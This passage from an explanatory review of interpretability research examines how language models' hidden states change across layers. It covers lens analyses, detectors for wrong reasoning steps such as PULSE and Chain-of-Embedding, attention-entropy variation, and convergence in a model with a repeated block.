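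Curth and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too loosely matched to reveal an effect of difficulty, and that averaging over many answer tokens hid it. Suppose a written solution has 100 tokens, and 95 of them settle at layer 18 on any problem. The other five contain the results of calculations, and settle at layer 20 on easy problems and layer 28 on hard ones. The averages are 18.1 and 18.5, so an eight-layer difference at those five tokens shrinks to 0.4. Csordás and colleagues also averaged over answer tokens in their multi-hop tests.

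A model that writes out its reasoning can also handle a harder problem by writing more, so each token of a long solution may need no more depth than a token of a short one. Requiring a single-token answer prevents this, so Curth and colleagues could find an effect of difficulty that is absent when models write full solutions.

### The same fact asked in different ways

When studying errors, it helps to hold familiarity as steady as possible. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote several prompts for each fact and looked for cases where Llama 2 7B Chat answered one wording correctly and another wrongly. The model correctly completed a sentence about Isaac Barrow's field of expertise, mathematics, but when asked what his professional field was, it replied that this was unclear. The model had evidently learned the fact,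 so unfamiliarity with the fact cannot explain the error, though one wording may have been more familiar than the other.

Using the logit lens, Jiang and colleagues counted how often the correct answer's first token ranked first before the output layer. At the layer where this was most common, the token ranked first in 78% of cases when the model answered correctly, but in only 31% when it answered wrongly. In some of the failures, the correct token gained probability at about layer 20, and later layers then suppressed it. Feed-forward sublayers near the end caused much of this suppression. Late change therefore contributed to the wrong answer in those cases.

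The two lenses disagree about when a wrong answer appears:

| Lens | Right answers become readable | Wrong answers become readable |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | in the middle-to-late layers | in the last two layers |
| Tuned lens | around layer 20 | before layer 20 |

Errors appear to settle late under the logit lens, but under the tuned lens they appear to be early predictions that later layers never replaced. Word frequency may partly explain why errors appear early under the tuned lens, which tends to favour common words in early layers. A reply such as "not clear" begins with a much more common word than "mathematics".

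A classifier trained on the answer's decoded probability at each layer, using both lenses, distinguished right from wrong answers with 88% accuracy. The researchers split the data at random, so different wordings of the same fact could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have made the task easier. The result shows that these probabilities differ between right and wrong answers, but the classifier could use any layer, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the late layers differ.

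### Volatile steps in medical reasoning

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, measured the hidden states of two models as the models answered medical questions in numbered steps. GPT labelled each step as containing a false statement or not. Two graduate students checked every answer with a wrong final choice and a sample of the others. For each step, the researchers averaged the token states at every layer and projected the resulting trajectory onto a plane. The trajectories of wrong steps were more volatile, especially in the middle-to-late layers.

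This gap persisted when the researchers compared steps with similar numbers of tokens and line breaks, so length is unlikely to explain all of it. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a short step can depend on an obscure fact. The researchers also did not compare familiar with unfamiliar facts. Their evidence for greater volatility comes from two-dimensional plots, and they did not report the size of the gap in the full hidden states.

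Their detector, PULSE, is a small neural network trained on the change in length and angle at each layer. Its AUROC for wrong steps on new medical questions was 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B. On biology questions, it was 0.73 and 0.79. Leaving out steps with words such as "might" or "possibly" hardly affected the results for Qwen, so PULSE was not simply detecting expressions of doubt. But a trained network can use any pattern in the trajectory, so these values do not show that wrong steps change more than correct ones.

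Zhao and colleagues also trained PULSE on different ranges of Qwen's 28 layers:

| Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.746 |
| 9–18 | 0.749 |
| 18–27 | 0.730 |
| 7–25 | 0.759 |
| All | 0.756 |

The last third of the network was the least informative, though the differences were small. If late change were the main sign of an error, the last third should have been the most informative.

### Longer paths to right answers

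In their Chain-of-Embedding experiments, which linked right answers to larger changes in length but smaller changes in angle, Wang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each layer and calculated

Mag = (1/L) · Σ ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖ / ‖h_L − h_0‖, summed over l = 0, …, L − 1

The formula divides by the distance between the endpoints, so it measures how indirect the path is. Two steps of lengths 3 and 4 give 0.5 in a straight line, where the endpoints are 7 apart, and 0.7 at right angles, where they are 5 apart. Correct answers therefore had more indirect paths.

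The researchers combined this measure with a similar one for angles into a score that should be higher for right answers. Averaged over seven models, the score's AUROC was 0.75 on mathematics, compared with 0.66 for the best existing method. The score's AUROC was 0.64–0.65 on reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension.

A simpler combination subtracts the angle measure from the length measure. For Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, it tended to rank right answers below wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.38, although length alone gave 0.75. Right answers in that model must therefore generally have had larger angles than wrong ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

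Wang and colleagues also tested easier and harder datasets separately. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the combined scores did slightly better than other methods on the easier sets and much better on the harder ones. Mixing easy and hard datasets therefore does not fully explain the difference between right and wrong answers. But problems within a dataset also vary in difficulty, and right answers may be more common on the easier ones.

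These results do not directly contradict those from PULSE, which concern single steps and a narrower range of layers. Ding and colleagues also found larger drift for right answers. These studies give little reason to expect that errors in general make hidden states change more, since whether right or wrong answers show more change depends on the measure and sometimes on the model.

### Variation along an answer

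Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Chain-of-Embedding, found in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that a signal's average level often failed to separate right from wrong answers. Two groups of answers can have the same average and still differ in how much the signal varies within each answer. One signal they studied was attention entropy, which is high when a token spreads its attention widely. They measured it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 101 evenly spaced positions in each answer and calculated its standard deviation.

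Attention entropy varied more within wrong answers than within correct ones on science, mathematics and logic questions. For science questions, the effect sizes convert to AUROCs of 0.71 at layer 3, 0.57 at layer 14 and 0.73 at layer 22. The other signal, the share of a hidden state's coordinates that are close to zero, showed no consistent pattern.

Answer length may contribute to this result. Taking 101 positions from every answer equalises the number of measurements, but not the length of the text. The highest possible entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of tokens available, so it is higher for longer answers, rising from 4.6 for 100 tokens to 6.0 for 400.

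The measurement also tracks one layer across the text, so it isn't direct evidence about change between layers. It does suggest checking how much late updates vary across an answer's tokens, since an average can hide a few large updates.

### Models that repeat one block

In a model that applies the same layers repeatedly, researchers can watch whether a state converges. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two initial layers turn the text into vectors e, a block R of four layers runs a chosen number of times, and two final layers help produce the prediction. The block starts from a random state s_0 and receives the input again at each repetition:

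s_i = R(e, s_(i-1))

The number of repetitions varied at random during training, averaging about 32, so the model had to make useful predictions at many depths. With 32 repetitions, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

To illustrate convergence, suppose the block halves a number and adds 4. Starting from 0, the states are 4, 6, 7 and 7.5. Starting from 20, they are 14, 11, 9.5 and 8.75. Both sequences approach 8, where another repetition changes nothing. In this example, a small change does show that little change remains, because each change is half the previous one. After a change of 0.5, the state can move only another 0.5 in total.

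Geiping and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after fewer repetitions on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, than on GSM8K. Their training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so GSM8K's maths problems were probably no less familiar than OpenBookQA's questions. Difficulty is therefore a more likely explanation than unfamiliarity, although GSM8K also requires a written solution, in which errors can accumulate.

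The speed of convergence also depended on context, just as the depth a token needed varied in other models with repeated layers. On some prompts that required numerical reasoning, the states in Geiping and colleagues' model orbited instead of settling at a point. So even with a repeated block, a state that keeps moving may be part of a regular computation and does not necessarily mean the model has failed to find an answer.

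In a standard transformer, a small change is much weaker evidence of convergence. The layers have different parameters, so a small update at layer 25 does not limit what layer 26 will do. The model also runs every layer on every token, and standard training does not require a usable prediction before the last layer. The last layers may have to prepare even an easy answer for output, as the two layers after the repeated block do in Geiping and colleagues' model. Those two layers could change the state sharply even after the block had converged.
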